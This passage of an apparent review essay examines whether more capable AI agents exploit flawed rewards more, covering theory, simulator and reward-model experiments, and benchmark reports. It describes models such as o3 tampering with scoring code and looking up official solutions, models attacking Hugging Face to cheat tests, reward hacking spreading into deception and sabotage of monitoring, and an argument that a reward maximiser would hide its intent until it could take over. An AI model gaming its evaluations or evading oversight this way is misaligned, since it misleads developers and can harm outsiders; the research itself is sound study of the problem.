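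$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy return can lower the true return.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom but 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, because the value lost by neglecting the kitchen never exceeds the value gained in the other rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

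The first proxy also fails if the robot can randomize its choices. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. Always cleaning the attic and flipping a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom earns an average of 1.5 under both. The proxy therefore ranks the second policy higher, even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the normal case. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. If the set of policies contains an "open set" (roughly, some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities), two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them values every policy the same. This is because average return is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action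 in each state, and two linear functions that never disagree about any small change in those frequencies must give the same ranking. The set of nearly optimal policies also contains an open set, so the theorem applies there too.

Safe proxies exist when the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, provided that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition on action frequencies to correct an earlier theorem.

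The definition gives Dewey some support. Adding policies to a set can create a hackable pair but never remove one, so an agent that can do more has fewer safe proxies. But the theorem also applies to weak agents, and it doesn't establish how likely any agent is to find the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under that definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if maximising it yields less true reward than the reference policy does.

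### Simulated agents of increasing capability

The most direct way to test Dewey's claim is to keep a flawed reward fixed while improving the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine flawed "proxy" rewards in four simulators. They trained agents on each proxy, scored them by the true reward, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

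| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Road traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Measures average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
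| COVID policy | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Measures health risk instead of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped cars never arrived. The change in behavior was abrupt, much as in the earlier invented example, where a slightly more capable agent switched to the exploit.

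Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in other ways. When they let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Giving the COVID agent better information through more testing lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, the proxy had caused no trouble when the networks grew, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, so a proxy that works under one kind of improvement may fail under another.

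Reward hacking occurred even where the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated, so a designer can't rely on a strong correlation as a safety check. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector they reported scored under 60% on at least one task, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is good evidence that a reward that is tolerable with a weaker agent can become harmful with a better one. But Pan and colleagues deliberately built in the flaws, and four of the nine flaws did no harm as networks grew. Some of the failures depend on what they chose to call the true reward. The larger COVID networks kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They count as failures only because they imposed restrictions before the public could see a reason for them. In the second Riverraid task, larger networks simply flew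 better and scored more points.

### Larger agents and larger reward models

With a reward model, the designer can improve the reward as well as the agent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of improving each in experiments with language models. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's outputs. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to check the results.

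Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original. One method, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model likes most. The gold score then follows

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the damage from over-optimising. For RL the formula is $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ with $\alpha$ unchanged would therefore double both the safe distance and the best score.

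Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. Using a larger agent did not make the results worse. Gao and colleagues compared agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. On this evidence, a designer could use a larger agent without needing a better reward, and could improve the reward by enlarging the reward model.

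However, Gao and colleagues tested only two agent sizes and warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using reward models that write out their judgements. When the reward model reasoned before scoring, the largest agent reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter agent peaked at about 320 steps, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. This fits Dewey's prediction better, though the experiment doesn't show why the larger agents declined earlier. The largest agent would still have been the best choice if training had stopped at its peak.

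*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives an idea of how much extra work stronger optimisation may require. It found that performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation gains nothing without more data. To make use of a doubled $K$, the designer must double $\log M$, which means squaring $M$. Someone who had needed 10,000 comparisons would then need 100 million. This is a steep price for optimising harder, but $K$ measures how far an agent has moved from its starting point, and a more capable agent may not have to move as far.

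A bigger reward model does not always help. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the reward model. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several much smaller ones on most types of exploit. These models came from different developers, whereas Gao and colleagues had varied size while keeping the data and design the same.

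### What deployed models do

By 2025 reward hacking had become common in some tests of commercial models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to cheat on programming and AI research tasks, for instance by interfering with the code that scored it. METR found such attempts in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. They were more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could read all the scoring code and the tasks may also have been harder. On one of those tasks, o3 tried to cheat in every run.

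Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. On one task, it planned to hack in 80% of 20 runs with the original instructions and in 80% when told not to cheat. When asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, it planned to hack in 95%. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it said no every time. Loosemore had expected that a machine clever enough to outwit people would notice mistakes in its instructions, but o3 could recognise the mismatch and exploited it anyway.

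Comparisons between models don't show a simple trend. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that results on frequency are mixed. The software company Cursor found that more capable models hacked more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On the coding benchmark ImpossibleBench, more capable models also hacked more, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On SpecBench, another coding benchmark, more capable models hacked less. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of tasks and used no exploits, while GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded at 79.5% and used exploits in 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%, and Thaman suggests that training with RL is linked to higher rates.

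How often models hack depends heavily on the test. In ImpossibleBench, the instructions contradict the automatic tests, so a model can pass only by exploiting them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that four models exploited the tests on 78% to 100% of these tasks, but hacked at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie, another benchmark. The ImpossibleBench figures show how models behave when honest work can't succeed, so they are a poor estimate of how often models cheat otherwise. In the terminal tasks, models also tended to hack more when the work was harder. This may help explain the mixed trends, because a better model can find more exploits but has less need of them unless people also give it harder work.

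The clearest comparison across generations comes from Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. The team, at Scale AI, used AI judges to examine 3,810 attempts that had passed various benchmarks, looking for deliberate exploits that affected the grade. These were the rates on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model tested |
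|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Most of the exploits involved looking up the official solution in a project's saved history. The rates count only tasks a model passed, which could make the newest models look better if they fail tasks that earlier models passed by cheating. But the rate also fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because the models may not have had the same access to the saved solutions.

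GPT-6 Astra probably still had the ability to search a project's history, but either used it less or was blocked from using it. So the rate of exploitation can fall while capability rises. METR had warned a year earlier that such a fall would need careful checking, since penalising the cheating that a monitor detects may teach a model to cheat less visibly.

Designers can also repair the reward itself. Luo and colleagues closed off the official solution to one problem, but a copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After a second repair, none did. They also describe earlier work in which one AI system searched for exploits while another removed them, cutting the success rate of attacks on the KernelBench benchmark from 62% to 0%. Better AI helps the designer as well as the agent, but the designer still has to keep up with the agent. Rogero reports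 that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked one way of fetching solutions, the agents tried others.

The evidence that reward design becomes more important as agents improve is less mixed. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training before anybody noticed. In July 2026 the models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. A flaw in a test endangered outsiders because the agents could act for long periods without supervision.

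Generality adds a further risk, because a bad reward for programming can damage a general model's behaviour in unrelated work. According to Rogero's summary of a November 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from ordinary chats but not from more complex tasks.

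### Do trained agents aim at reward?

Dewey's 2011 argument was about agents that choose actions to get reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that RL does not generally produce such agents. The essay deals with policy-gradient methods, a common family of RL algorithms in which reward makes an agent more likely to repeat the kinds of action that led to it.

Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The rewards come while the robot is dealing with rubbish, so training strengthens whatever made it notice the rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out that the button produces reward, but training has never strengthened any tendency to seek the button, so this knowledge alone gives the robot no reason to press it. If the robot has come to care about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone,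 since pressing it could change what the robot cares about. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that AIXI is a guide to systems that people actually train.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They call tampering "a uniquely rational solution" for an agent that is seriously trying to maximise reward. If people could shut the agent down for tampering, it would behave well to avoid suspicion until it had a workable plan to take over. The prospect of tampering alone would therefore give it reasons to preserve itself and deceive people. Like Dewey's similar argument, this one describes what a reward maximiser would do but leaves open whether training produces one.

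Turner later argued in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that a model that writes a program to fool a test has found an unintended way to do the task, which doesn't prove that it wants reward for its own sake. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on the post argued that models like o3 do want to "solve the task", but that their idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

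In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does. They made two copies of each of several versions of o3 saved during an RL run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. Then they gave both a task that the copies could finish only by breaking a promise.

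A version from early in the run broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version often wrote out this reasoning.

This counts against part of Turner's original argument. The robot with the button had no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, but language models have read about rewards and graders before RL begins. Turner now concedes this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. However, the o3 experiment did not show the kind of agent Dewey feared. The model tried to do what it thought the grader would approve and did not interfere with the grader. The test also can't distinguish seeking approval for its own sake from seeking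 it as a means to something else.

If Turner is right, the 2011 argument mostly doesn't apply to systems trained in this way, because they have no general drive to take control of their rewards. Most of the 2014 principle would still hold, because a vacuum cleaner that happens to dump its dirt and clean it up again will learn to repeat this, whether or not it has a concept of reward. A more capable agent tries more things, so a flawed reward has more chances to reinforce harmful behavior. The sudden switch in the invented exploit example would be less likely, though, because the agent in that example calculated its odds instead of learning by trial and error.

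Turner's view also suggests that designers can sometimes leave a reward flawed and change what the agent learns from it. Anthropic tried this in a 2025 study using "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still earns reward by hacking, but it is following instructions in doing so, and the wider misbehaviour mostly doesn't appear. Rogero notes that researchers have found gaps in this protection and don't fully understand why it works, and Anthropic recommends it only alongside other safeguards.
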